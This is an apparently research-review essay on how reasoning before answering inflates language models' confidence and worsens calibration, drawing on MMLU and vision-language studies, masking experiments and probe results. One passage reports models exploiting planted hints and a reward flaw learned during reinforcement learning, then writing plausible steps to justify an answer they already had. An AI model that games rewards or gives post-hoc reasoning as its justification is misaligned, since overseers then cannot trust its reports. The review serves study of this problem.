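Accuracy rose overall when the models reasoned before answering. All seven models also became more confident in both right and wrong answers, and the average increase was larger for wrong ones. Fu and colleagues suspect that the reasoning itself inflates the probability of the chosen letter, since the model predicts the letter from both the question and its own reasoning.

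The gain in accuracy varied by subject. In subjects such as history and moral disputes it was close to zero or negative, yet confidence in wrong answers still rose, so the higher confidence there doesn't simply reflect better answers. If someone sent every answer with an option probability below 0.9 to a human checker, fewer of the wrong history answers would probably be checked after reasoning, with few or no extra right answers to compensate.

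MMLU has about 280 questions per subject on average, so a change of two or three percentage points in one model's accuracy on a single subject could easily be chance. The rise in confidence is less likely to be chance because it appears in every model.

### Calibration, and questions where the option stayed the same

Fu and colleagues conclude that reasoning worsens calibration by increasing the proportion of wrong answers that have high confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose in five of the seven models, very sharply in one, but fell slightly in the two from OpenAI.

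| Model | ECE, direct answers | ECE, reasoned answers | ECE where both answers chose the same option |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | Worse after reasoning |
| Four other open-weight models | Lower | Higher | Worse after reasoning |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | Worse after reasoning |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | Worse after reasoning |

The two exceptions may not show that larger commercial models have better-calibrated confidence, because ECE can fall when only accuracy improves. A model that is always certain, as GPT-4 was on school mathematics, has an ECE equal to its error rate, so making fewer mistakes lowers its ECE even if its confidence stays the same. GPT-4o's ECE of 0.11 is what a model would get if it were always certain and right 89% of the time.

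For the last column of the table, Fu and colleagues used only the questions on which a model chose the same option with and without reasoning. Accuracy on those questions is the same in both rounds, so any change in the ECE must come from the probabilities. On these questions, the ECE worsened for all seven models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

An example shows how a model's ECE can improve overall but worsen on the questions where its answer stayed the same. The totals match GPT-4o's two ECE values, but everything else is invented.

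| | Questions | Right (direct / reasoned) | Confidence (direct / reasoned) | ECE (direct / reasoned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same option both times | 80 | 72 / 72 | 0.92 / 0.97 | 0.02 / 0.07 |
| Different options | 20 | 5 / 14 | 0.82 / 0.97 | 0.57 / 0.27 |
| All questions | 100 | 77 / 86 | 0.90 / 0.97 | 0.13 / 0.11 |

On MMLU, reasoning changes 20 of the model's 100 answers and gets nine more questions right. On those 20 questions, the model is badly overconfident when it answers directly and less so after reasoning, which is enough to lower the overall ECE. On the other 80, accuracy stays the same because the answers don't change, but the model becomes more confident.

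The 80 questions aren't a fair sample of the test. A direct answer is more likely to be right if the model gives the same answer after reasoning, so in the example the model gets 90% of these questions right, compared with 77% of all questions when it answers directly. Someone who knew that the two answers matched would be justified in being somewhat more confident. In Fu and colleagues' data, though, confidence rose more than the accuracy of these answers justified. If the models had been clearly underconfident on these questions when they answered directly, higher confidence would have lowered the ECE.

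### Two sample answers

Two of the complete responses that Fu and colleagues print show that the quality of a reasoning trace can be only loosely related to the quality of the final answer.

One question asks which of four options is *not* a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The model starts its reasoning with a sensible list of symptoms that includes a rapid heartbeat. It then accepts all four options as symptoms, even bradycardia, an abnormally slow heartbeat, claiming that anaphylaxis "can cause a rapid heartbeat to slow down". It still chooses bradycardia, which is correct. The answer doesn't follow from the reasoning, and the model may well have given the same answer without reasoning at all.

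The other question describes two short scenarios and asks in which of them the narrator does something clearly wrong by ordinary American moral standards. In the first, the narrator tells a two-year-old to get out and never come back, and in the second, the narrator spends the grocery money on weed. The model classifies the first as acceptable and the second as wrong, then picks the matching option, C, with a probability of 94%. C is incorrect. Unlike the anaphylaxis trace, this one is coherent. Once the model has written down its two judgements, C is the only option that matches them, so 94% is a reasonable probability that C fits the trace, but it is too high as a probability that telling a toddler to leave forever is acceptable.

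These two examples, out of more than 100,000, illustrate what can happen but can't show how common either kind of answer is. To tell whether reasoning raised the probability of C to 94%, one also needs to know the probability before reasoning. Evidence for a general effect has to come from the averages.

### Whether confidence rises more on wrong answers

The averages are also hard to compare because a model's right answers usually start with higher probabilities than its wrong ones, so they have less room to rise. An answer at 0.95 can gain at most 0.05, while one at 0.50 can gain up to 0.50.

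To see how much this could matter, suppose that reasoning multiplies the odds of every chosen option by the same factor $k$, whether the option is right or wrong. An option with probability $p$ before reasoning then has the probability

$$p' = \frac{kp}{1 - p + kp}$$

afterwards. With $k = 9$, an option at 0.50 rises to 0.90, a gain of 0.40. An option at 0.90 rises to about 0.99, a gain of only 0.09. If the wrong answers start around 0.50 and the right ones around 0.90, confidence rises more than four times as much on the wrong answers, even though reasoning did exactly the same thing to both.

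*Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), a paper about passing questions from cheaper to more expensive models, reports that GPT-4o-mini returned a probability of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions and GPT-4o on 22.7%. These rates depend on the prompt, so they are only a rough guide to Fu and colleagues' direct answers. Reasoning can't raise a probability that is already 1.0, and most answers given with that probability are presumably right.

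In this simple model the order of the answers also stays the same, so the AUROC doesn't change. Confidence can therefore rise more on average for wrong answers and still rank answers just as well as before. A better test of whether confidence rises "especially" for wrong answers would compare right and wrong answers that had the same probability before reasoning.

The probabilities a model gives after reasoning are still a poor measure of correctness. If reasoning helped a model recognise its own mistakes, it would lower the probability of wrong answers, or at least raise their odds by a smaller factor than those of right answers. A ninefold increase in the odds of both right and wrong answers still raises the probability of a wrong answer from 0.50 to 0.90.

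The averages also cover different sets of wrong answers, because reasoning corrects some mistakes and introduces others. Suppose a model makes 40 mistakes when it answers directly, 30 with a probability of 0.5 and ten with 0.9, for an average of 0.6. Reasoning corrects 20 of the mistakes at 0.5 and changes no other answer or probability. The average for wrong answers then rises to 0.7, although the model hasn't become more confident in any of the remaining ones.

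The same-option analysis avoids this second problem because both rounds have the same questions and answers. Changes in accuracy therefore can't explain the change in ECE. The analysis doesn't address the ceiling, however. ECE pools right and wrong answers, so a higher value shows that confidence exceeded accuracy overall, but not whether confidence rose more on right answers or wrong ones. The analysis also excludes, by design, every question on which reasoning changed the model's answer, and those are the questions where reasoning is most useful.

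Mei and colleagues used a similar control when measuring stated confidence. They looked only at questions that a model got wrong at every level of reasoning effort, and found that calibration on those questions got worse as the model reasoned more.

The evidence for "even" is therefore considerably stronger than for "especially". Every model's confidence rose on wrong answers, and the same-option analysis makes it hard to attribute the miscalibration to a change in which questions the models got wrong. On average, confidence rose more on wrong answers than on correct ones, but this may reflect the answers' starting confidence more than the effect of reasoning.

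### Other prompts

Fu and colleagues used only one pair of prompts. The step-by-step prompt requires at least three steps on every question, even when the model only has to remember a date or a name. A prompt that let the model stop after one sentence might raise the probabilities less. The same-option analysis can't test this because it uses the same two prompts.

Some evidence from a different set-up suggests that the written reasoning itself affects calibration, not just the instruction to produce it. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) studies whether models can decide when to answer a multiple-choice question and when to decline. The model first reasons and answers, and a second prompt then asks for its confidence in that answer. The second prompt contains either the answer letter alone or the letter and the reasoning. Including the reasoning gave a higher ECE. The model judges the same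 answers in both versions, so accuracy can't explain the difference. Leaving out the reasoning also led to better final decisions in 10 of 12 cases. However, this confidence comes from a separate question and may not behave like the probability of the letter in the original answer.

### Tests with images

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only on MMLU and that, apart from the two OpenAI models, their models were fairly small. Welch and colleagues came closest to replicating the study, using vision-language models, which read images as well as text. They ran four of these models on four sets of questions, with and without a request for step-by-step reasoning, keeping the parameters the same. Asking for reasoning worsened the ECE of the answer's probability in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and question set.

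Of the four sets, MMMU-Pro-Vision is the closest match for MMLU. It is an expert-level multiple-choice exam in which the model has to read everything from an image. The table also gives the *prediction rejection ratio*, a measure of discrimination based on how quickly the error rate falls when the least confident answers are discarded first. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random order scores 0.

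| Model on MMMU-Pro-Vision | Accuracy (direct / reasoned) | ECE (direct / reasoned) | Rejection ratio (direct / reasoned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 19.0% / 18.9% | 0.581 / 0.682 | 0.118 / 0.036 |
| InternVL3-9B | 28.9% / 29.8% | 0.168 / 0.468 | 0.425 / 0.143 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 38.1% / 46.0% | 0.485 / 0.525 | 0.450 / 0.123 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 42.9% / 56.7% | 0.431 / 0.410 | 0.521 / 0.124 |

InternVL3-9B resembles LLaMA3.1-8B on MMLU. Its accuracy barely changed, but its ECE almost tripled. If the model was overconfident at every level of confidence, which seems likely with calibration errors this large, its average confidence rose from about 46% to about 77%.

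Qwen3-VL-32B is more like GPT-4o. It is the only model whose ECE improved on this exam, and it also had the largest gain in accuracy, 14 points. On the same assumption, its average confidence rose from about 86% to about 98%, a slightly smaller rise than in accuracy. Its rejection ratio fell from 0.521 to 0.124, so its probabilities became much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones even as its ECE improved. It is unknown whether the same happened to GPT-4o on MMLU, but its better ECE does not rule it out.

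The fall in the rejection ratio is also relevant to the ceiling problem. If reasoning had multiplied the odds of every answer by the same factor, the ranking would have stayed the same. The ranking got worse in all four models, so in these cases reasoning did more than push every answer towards a limit.

Another of the four sets asks the models to identify cat and dog breeds in photographs. Welch and colleagues included it as a control because reasoning should be of little use there, a bit like the history questions on MMLU. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 76.2%, and its ECE rose from 0.061 to 0.170. But Gemma3-4B gained five points of accuracy, and its ECE fell by almost half.

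The replication differs from the original in its results for right and wrong answers. Welch and colleagues report that the probability of the final answer rises at nearly the same rate for both as the trace progresses. They measure the change differently, comparing the probability of the model's post-reasoning answer with and without the trace, so that both probabilities belong to the same answer. They also group questions by whether the answer was right before and after reasoning. Confidence rose in all four groups, including the one where reasoning changed a right answer to a wrong one. This supports the preprint's title better than the published title.

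Welch and colleagues found mixed results when they compared Qwen3-VL-8B, answering directly, with a "Thinking" version built on the same base model and trained to reason. On three of the four sets, the Thinking version's rejection ratio dropped further than with prompted reasoning. On MMMU-Pro-Vision it dropped much less, from 0.450 to 0.357, and accuracy rose from 38.1% to 56.6%. The two versions have different parameters, so this comparison isolates the effect of the reasoning trace less cleanly than prompting does.

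### Newer text models

The seven models in the original study are now two years old, and current models get nearly all MMLU questions right. Repeating the study with the best current models would produce few wrong answers to analyse, and some of those would be marked wrong only because of errors in the answer key.

The evidence for newer text models is indirect. Ding and colleagues had to correct Qwen3.5-27B's option probabilities much more strongly after reasoning, and their questions weren't limited to four options. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) reports the same problem as a practical obstacle in tests of reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash, on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. It describes the probabilities of the models' final answers as "heavily saturated" after a long trace.

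Kumaran's solution on MMLU-Pro was to cut the trace off at 95% of its length and read the probabilities there. On the hard SuperGPQA questions this was too early, because the model often hadn't settled on an option yet. Between that point and the end of the trace, Kumaran's measure of saturation for Gemini rose from about 9% to 71%, while the AUROC rose only from 0.52 to 0.58. The last 5% of the trace made the model far more confident, but its confidence became only slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This result compares two points in a trace, not a direct answer with a reasoned one.

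Michael and colleagues had planned to compare option probabilities with accuracy for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. They found that a phrase such as "the answer should be: C" in the reasoning trace biases the probability of the letter that follows, and they reported the results with that warning. The option probabilities were high. They tended to exceed the confidence the same models stated, and were usually somewhat worse calibrated. Because the models reasoned before all of these answers, the analysis doesn't show what the option probabilities would have been without reasoning.

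Reasoning has a less consistent effect on questions without answer options. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) compares Llama-3.1-70B with and without step-by-step reasoning on two sets of trivia questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. In one set of seven confidence scores on PopQA, reasoning lowered the ECE for four and raised it for three. The counts were the same in a set of seven on TriviaQA. The MMLU result therefore doesn't necessarily apply to every kind of question or every confidence score.

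MMLU-Pro would be a good test for repeating the study. The four models that Kumaran tested on it without reasoning, including GPT-4o, got between 29% and 49% right, so there would be many wrong answers to examine. One of them, Qwen3 235B, also took the test with reasoning. But Kumaran read its probabilities before the end of the reasoning trace and calibrated them separately in the two modes, so the probability levels with and without reasoning can't be compared directly. Kumaran had no option probabilities for two of the four reasoning models in the study, Kimi K2 Think and GPT-oss-120B.

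## Why reasoning raises the probability of the chosen option

When a model reasons before answering, its reasoning usually names or implies one of the options. This makes the answer letter easy to predict from the preceding text, so the model gives that letter a high probability. Fu and colleagues proposed this explanation for the rise in confidence they found on MMLU. If it is correct, the probability should rise whether or not the reasoning is sound.

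### One trace and the average over all traces

A direct answer has the probability $P(a \mid x)$ and a reasoned one $P(a \mid x, r)$, where $x$ is the question, $r$ the trace and $a$ the answer. The software samples the trace, so the model could have written a different one. To get the overall probability that the model will give answer $a$ after reasoning, one has to average over every trace it might write, weighting each by its probability:

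$$\bar{P}(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

Suppose a model reasons about the same four-option question ten times. Six traces end with answer B and four with answer C, and each time the model gives its answer a probability of 0.99.

| | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|
| After each of the six traces that conclude B | 0.99 | 0.003 |
| After each of the four traces that conclude C | 0.003 | 0.99 |
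| Average over the ten traces | 0.60 | 0.40 |

A single run gives a probability of 0.99 to whichever option the model chooses. Only the average across runs, about 0.60 for B, shows that the model could easily have answered differently. Since B and C can't both be right, at least four of the ten answers at 0.99 must be wrong.

The single-run confidence would overstate accuracy even if the averages across runs were perfectly calibrated. If B were right on 60% of questions like this one and C on the other 40%, a single reasoned answer would be right 52% of the time ($0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4$), but with a confidence of 0.99.

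The gap between 0.99 and 0.60 has a general form. If the model always picks the most probable option at the end of a trace, then

$$\sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\,\max_a P(a \mid x, r) \;\geq\; \max_a \bar{P}(a \mid x)$$

The left side averages the probability of each trace's own top option, which is B in some runs and C in others. The right side uses the same option for every trace. The two sides are equal only when the same option comes top after every trace. Otherwise, the top option's probability in a single run is, on average, higher than the probability of any one option averaged over all traces.

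The direct-answer probability $P(a \mid x)$ need not equal that average over traces. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) and *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) both give the two quantities different symbols for this reason. A model that answers directly has to produce the letter using only what it can compute in a single step, without going through the possible traces and counting the answers they lead to.

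In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B artificial puzzles in which it had to apply a chain of rules to pick one of several candidates. When it answered directly, it was right 17.8% of the time, which is what guessing would achieve. When it wrote out its reasoning, it was right 51.1% of the time. The probabilities it assigned to the candidates when answering directly contained no useful information about which one it would choose after reasoning.

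If the direct probability equaled the average, the inequality would guarantee that reasoning never lowers the option probability on average. But the two can differ, so experiments have to determine whether reasoning raises or lowers the probability, and by how much.

### When higher confidence is justified

A rise in confidence after reasoning can be justified. A person has good reason to be surer of the answer to a long division after working it out, and a model that ended every reasoning trace with a probability of 0.99 on its chosen option would be well calibrated if it were right 99% of the time.

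A coherent reasoner can't expect its belief in a particular answer to go up. If it expected that, it should already believe the answer more strongly. Statisticians call this the martingale property. A reasoner's present belief in a claim equals the average of its later beliefs over everything it might learn.

Averages over traces have this property automatically. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, calculate an answer's probability at each point in a trace by averaging over all the ways the model might continue from there. In the example, B's probability starts at 0.60. Some traces raise it to 0.99 and others lower it to 0.003, but its average over all the traces stays at 0.60 throughout.

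The probability of the *chosen* option rises in every run. It goes from 0.60 to 0.99 in the six runs that end with B, and from 0.40 to 0.99 in the four that end with C. The average gain is 0.47, even though neither B nor C gains anything on average across the ten runs. Part of any measured rise therefore comes from looking only at the option that the trace ended with, and a perfectly coherent reasoner would show such a rise too.

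To test for the martingale property, researchers have to follow the same claim from start to finish. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, did this with forecasts of real events, with opinions from a debating forum and with decisions to accept or reject scientific papers. A second model read the reasoning and scored how strongly the first model seemed to believe the claim, at the beginning ($b_{\text{prior}}$) and at the end. They then fitted a line to the change in belief:

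$$\Delta b = \beta_1\, b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \epsilon$$

A coherent reasoner would have a slope $\beta_1$ of zero. A slope of 0.1 would mean that a claim that starts at 0.8 gains 0.05 more than one that starts at 0.3, so reasoning would favour claims to which the model already assigned a higher probability. He et al. call this *belief entrenchment* and found it widespread across models, prompts and subjects. Where the truth was known, stronger entrenchment was associated with worse Brier scores.

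This is good evidence that written reasoning often argues for the view it started from. It is weaker evidence about option probabilities, because the questions had no lettered options and the second model judged belief from wording, so a more assertive tone towards the end of a trace could look like a stronger belief.

### A direct test with vision-language models

Welch and colleagues provide the most thorough test of why the option probability rises. They call the proposed cause *implicit answer conditioning*. As a trace converges on a conclusion, it narrows the plausible next tokens until the answer is almost certain given the text. At that point, the probability measures how well the answer fits the trace. In one of their examples, the right answer is 2 inches, but the model answers 3 inches both with and without reasoning. As the trace converges on 3, the probability of that wrong answer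 rises well above its value without reasoning.

The results on MMMU-Pro-Vision in the previous section come from the same study, which ran four models with and without a request to reason, plus the Thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B, on four sets of questions:

| Set | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| OK-VQA | Answer a question about a picture in one or two words, using outside knowledge |
| MathVista | Solve mathematical problems about charts and diagrams, some with options |
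| MMMU-Pro-Vision | Answer expert-level multiple-choice questions shown as images |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | Identify the breed of a cat or dog |

On MMMU-Pro-Vision, the answers were almost always a single token. On the other benchmarks, an answer's probability is usually the product of the probabilities of several tokens.

The prediction rejection ratio, their main measure, works as follows. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 answers wrong, and someone discards its answers one by one, least confident first, and keeps track of the error rate among the rest. If confidence has nothing to do with correctness, the error rate stays around 40%. If confidence ranks the answers perfectly, the 40 wrong ones go first, and the error rate reaches zero after 40 discards. The ratio compares the model's actual curve with these two extremes:

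$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{\text{area between the model's curve and the random curve}}{\text{area between the perfect curve and the random curve}}$$

A negative score means that the model tends to be more confident when it is wrong than when it is right. The ratio depends little on how many answers are right, so it can be used to compare direct answers with reasoned ones even when reasoning also changes accuracy.

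The table gives the ratio for Qwen3-VL-8B. Each cell has three values, for direct answers, for prompted reasoning and for the Thinking version.

| Set | Answer probability | Self-checking | Agreement over ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.710 / 0.231 / 0.120 | 0.709 / 0.314 / 0.538 | 0.525 / 0.264 / 0.223 |
| OK-VQA | 0.525 / 0.241 / 0.110 | 0.465 / 0.441 / 0.190 | 0.436 / 0.478 / 0.502 |
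| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.450 / 0.123 / 0.357 | 0.380 / 0.409 / 0.112 | 0.107 / 0.434 / 0.455 |
| MathVista | 0.432 / 0.219 / 0.011 | 0.473 / 0.557 / 0.291 | 0.345 / 0.684 / 0.767 |

Prompted reasoning lowered the ratio for answer probability in all 16 combinations of model and question set, and worsened calibration in 13 of them. The ratio fell even for Qwen3-VL-8B on OK-VQA, where the reasoning traces averaged only 49 tokens, about two sentences.

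The Thinking version gives the starkest figure. It got 80.3% of the MathVista questions right, up from 63.6% for the ordinary version's direct answers, but a ratio of 0.011 means that its answer probabilities were almost useless for finding the mistakes. (On some questions the signal may even point the wrong way. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, reports an 8-billion-parameter text model whose more probable answers were more often wrong when reasoning was on, a result that a later section takes up.)

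### The same rise for right and wrong answers

As the previous section reported, the probability of the final answer rose at nearly the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong. Welch and colleagues write the rise for an answer $\hat{y}$ with confidence score $s$ as

$$\Delta s = s(\hat{y} \mid x, r) - s(\hat{y} \mid x)$$

They treat a similar average $\Delta s$ for right and wrong answers as the signature of implicit answer conditioning.

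A positive average $\Delta s$ is weak evidence on its own, because $\hat{y}$ is the option the trace ended with, and the chosen option gains probability in the worked example without any incoherence. A uniform rise, like the ninefold increase in odds in the previous section, would not damage the ranking. The ranking gets worse when the size of the rise varies between answers for reasons mostly unrelated to correctness. For example, if a right answer rises from 0.70 to 0.97 and a wrong one from 0.60 to 0.99, the wrong answer now ranks higher.

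Longer traces went with lower confidence on every measure, even after Welch and colleagues controlled for whether the answer was right, probably because models write more about questions that are hard for them. This rules out the simplest explanation based on length, that more text always means more confidence. We can't infer from it how confidence would change if a model wrote more about the same question, because difficulty affects both length and confidence.

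Repetition of the answer is a better predictor. The more often a trace mentions the model's final answer, the higher that answer's probability. This correlation appears in every model and question set, and it holds when only wrong answers are considered. Agreement and self-checking are almost unrelated to the number of mentions.

### Removing the answer from the trace

A correlation with mentions could have another cause. For example, a model might repeat an answer more often on easy questions. Welch and colleagues therefore masked every exact occurrence of the final answer in Qwen3-VL-8B's reasoning traces and had the model recompute the probability of that answer. As a control, they masked an equal number of randomly chosen tokens.

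Masking doesn't change the answers, so accuracy can't change. The test covers only questions whose answer appears in the trace, 3,900 of them for OK-VQA. The table shows the prediction rejection ratio.

| What precedes the answer | OK-VQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| No trace (direct answer) | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Full trace | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Trace with the answer masked | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Trace with random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

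On OK-VQA, reasoning makes confidence worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Masking mentions of the answer in the reasoning reverses nearly all of this loss, while random masking reverses only a little. This strongly suggests that the mentions themselves inflate the probability of the chosen option. Even with the answer masked, confidence after reasoning is no better for detecting mistakes than confidence in a direct answer.

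Compared with random masking, hiding the answer improves the ratio by nearly the same amount on MathVista (0.23) as on OK-VQA (0.27). The MathVista result looks much weaker without that comparison, with a gain from 0.115 to 0.200. Random masking does harm there, probably because a calculation with missing numbers stops making sense. Masking also can't remove what the remaining text implies. If a trace reads "12 apples minus 5 apples leaves", the model can fill in the 7. Welch and colleagues also note that the answer need not appear word for word.

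In a small extra experiment, Welch and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B reason about and answer 200 MathVista questions, then do so again several times in the same conversation, with all its earlier traces and answers in context. The answers' log-probabilities were clearly below zero in the first round but close to zero from the second round on, so the model was by then practically certain of each answer. They attribute this to the model repeating itself, since it had learned nothing new between rounds.

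None of these tests used a text-only model, and the cleanest one used questions without options. The answer would be harder to mask in a multiple-choice trace, because it can appear as a letter, as the option's wording or as a paraphrase, and the letter A is also an English word. Images may also make the effect larger, because a picture can remain ambiguous while the written argument about it becomes increasingly definite. A text question has no such separate source of doubt.

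Still, two results for text models in the previous section fit the same explanation. Michael and colleagues noticed the bias after phrases like "the answer should be: C", and Kumaran found the saturation at the very end of the trace, where a model normally states its conclusion.

### Why agreement and self-checking hold up better

Agreement across runs directly estimates the average over traces. In the worked example, ten runs give an agreement of 0.6, which is B's share of the traces. The probability of 0.99 in each run doesn't affect this figure.

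Sampling many answers doesn't help unless one compares them. Welch and colleagues also tested a measure that samples ten answers and averages their negative log-probabilities. In the worked example, that average would be 0.01, close to perfect certainty, even though the answers split six to four. On MathVista, this measure's rejection ratio fell from 0.440 for Qwen3-VL-8B's direct answers to 0.279 with prompted reasoning and 0.036 in the Thinking version. The rejection ratio for agreement among ten answers rose from 0.345 to 0.684 and 0.767.

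Across the four models, prompted reasoning raised agreement's rejection ratio in 12 of the 16 combinations, and the four exceptions were all on the pet photographs. Calibration improved in all 16. Answer probability usually had the lowest ECE of the three measures without reasoning, while agreement usually had the lowest with reasoning. Measuring agreement with reasoning requires ten full traces per question, although they can run in parallel.

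The pet photographs, the study's control set, are an exception. Averaging over traces doesn't correct an error that all the traces share, so if a model misreads the same feature of a photograph every time, all ten runs may give the same wrong breed.

Prompted reasoning had mixed effects on self-checking, lowering its rejection ratio in 10 of the 16 combinations and raising it in six. Self-checking didn't show the general inflation seen in answer probabilities. The design of the prompt may explain this. It shows the model the image, the question and the answer it gave, but not the trace, so the earlier argument can't push up the probability of "yes". For reasoned answers, the model writes a new explanation of why it is or isn't confident before it says yes or no. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, discussed in the previous section, also found better calibration when the second prompt left the reasoning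 out.

### Confidence that is high from the start

In implicit answer conditioning, an answer's probability rises as the model writes its reasoning. But some answers have a high probability almost from the first sentence, so they may have been determined before the model wrote any reasoning.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, gave small models mathematics and programming problems with a shortcut to the solution, so that they would know where the answer came from. In the simplest version, the prompt stated what a Stanford professor thought the answer was. In another, the question's number was secretly the answer, and the model had learned to exploit this during reinforcement learning. In a third, training rewarded right answers and also certain wrong ones, such as any number divisible by five.

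ConfLens stops the trace after each step, forces the model to answer, and measures how concentrated its probabilities are on a few possible next tokens. It then takes the area under the resulting curve, so confidence that rises early scores higher than confidence that rises late. A trace counted as shortcut reasoning if its answer passed only because of the hint or the faulty reward. Confidence tended to start high in these traces, while it grew step by step in traces without shortcuts.

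On mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-3B, a shortcut trace scored higher than an honest one 78% of the time when the hint was open and 87% of the time when it was hidden. GPT-4o, which read only the text of the traces, was worse at detecting shortcuts. The written steps looked plausible because the model had written them to reach an answer it already had.

When a reasoning trace argues for an answer the model had already settled on, it doesn't justify more confidence in that answer. The model would have written much the same trace if the answer had been wrong, so the final probability of 0.99 reflects no more evidence than the model had at the start.

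On an ordinary exam, a model can be confident early because it knows the answer. Zhang and colleagues planted the shortcuts in their questions, so their result doesn't show that early confidence is a bad sign in general. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues tested 16 models on mathematics and science questions and measured when an answer's averaged probability passes a threshold and stays above it. Model-task combinations with high accuracy reached that point earlier than was typical for the task.

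The difficulty of the question seems to matter most. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, from unfinished traces. They forced the models to answer early and trained a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. They also used a third model to check whether the text so far pointed to an answer.

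On a cleaned-up version of MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, long before the answer could be inferred from the text. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates, which suggests that the models were still working out the answer as they wrote. Stopping each trace once the probe's confidence was high saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU but only 30% on GPQA Diamond, at similar accuracy.

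In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced Qwen3 models to answer four-option questions at different points in their reasoning. In about half the cases, the answer stayed the same from the direct answer to the end of the trace, ignoring changes that soon reversed. In the rest, the reasoning changed the answer at least once. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the reasoning did nothing, because, as *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) points out, a model may consider alternatives and then return to its first choice.

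Early settling may explain the anaphylaxis trace from Fu and colleagues, in which the model accepted all four options as symptoms and still picked the one that wasn't. The probability of that option was about ten percentage points higher than in the direct answer, although the reasoning didn't support it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) suggests that a model that starts out very confident and makes a mistake partway through the trace may do better to return to its first belief than to follow the faulty reasoning. This doesn't explain the ten-point increase, which might simply occur because a sentence beginning "However, the correct answer is" makes anything other than an option letter less likely to come next.

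### What an early reading measures

Forcing an answer halfway through a trace shows the answer the model would give if it had to stop there. Averaging over continuations, as Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues do, shows the answer it will probably reach in the end. Partway through a long calculation that the model reliably gets right, the forced answer can be a blind guess even though the final answer is already nearly certain. A probe may detect the forced answer, the probable final answer, or something else.

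Han and colleagues trained probes on Qwen3.5-4B's activations as it solved the artificial puzzles, and found that the final answer became readable mainly when the model was about to write it. From the activations at the token just before the reasoning first mentioned a wrong candidate, a probe could identify that candidate 96.6% of the time, but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, barely above chance. Sixteen tokens before the final answer was first mentioned in the conclusion, the probe did no better than guessing, but one token before, it was right 85.7% of the time.

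So a probe that seems to reveal a decision may only reveal the next word. But this doesn't overturn the results on MMLU. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with thinking switched on, they could read the final answer more strongly than the next answer mentioned. The model, the questions and the type of probe all differed between the two tests, so it is unclear which difference reversed the result.

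*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) gives another reason for caution, based on written calculations. A probe may be able to read the eventual answer before the model would give it. When forced to answer partway through a calculation, the models in that study usually became reliably correct only near the end.

The timing of the increase also varies between kinds of models. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, the probability of the final answer stayed nearly flat through the trace in most ordinary chat models. In models that had learned to reason by imitating a larger reasoning model, it often jumped near the end, frequently at the last step. Qwen3-32B's curve was mostly flat, except on GPQA. Implicit answer conditioning predicts a late jump when a model states its conclusion at the end. A flat curve means the trace added little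 to the answer's probability, so the inflation Welch and colleagues measured can't be equally strong in every model and on every task.

### An analogy with people

People also become more confident in an answer when they explain it. Fu et al. cite a 1991 article by the psychologist D. J. Koehler, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, and sum up the effect as "explaining is believing". He et al. similarly compare belief entrenchment to confirmation bias, the human habit of seeking and interpreting evidence in ways that favour what one already thinks.

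Fu and colleagues ran no experiments with people and say they use these analogies only to interpret their results. The human findings concern how sure people feel, or say they feel, about a claim, whereas the option probability is the probability the model assigns to the option's letter as the next token. That probability can reach 0.99 just because the previous sentence ended with "so the answer must be C".

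## Longer reasoning and stated confidence in wrong answers

A model's stated confidence needn't rise with the probability it assigns to its chosen option, because it answers "how confident are you?" in separate text, which could say 60% even when that probability is much higher. In practice, reasoning models usually state high confidence, even in wrong answers. Whether more reasoning worsens this overconfidence depends largely on whether it improves the answers.

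### Four reasoning models on five tests

Mei and colleagues tested four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and an experimental thinking version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Four of their five question sets were multiple-choice: ARC-Challenge, which covers school science; GPQA; five of the harder MMLU subjects; and StrategyQA, whose questions need unstated reasoning steps. The fifth, SimpleQA, has questions with short factual answers and no options. The models stated a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. Mei and colleagues used only this stated confidence because they had no access to token probabilities.

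The models' stated confidence was typically above 85%, even when their answers were wrong. This raised the expected calibration error (ECE) only slightly on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, because the models got most of the questions right. The ECE was much higher on the other three datasets.

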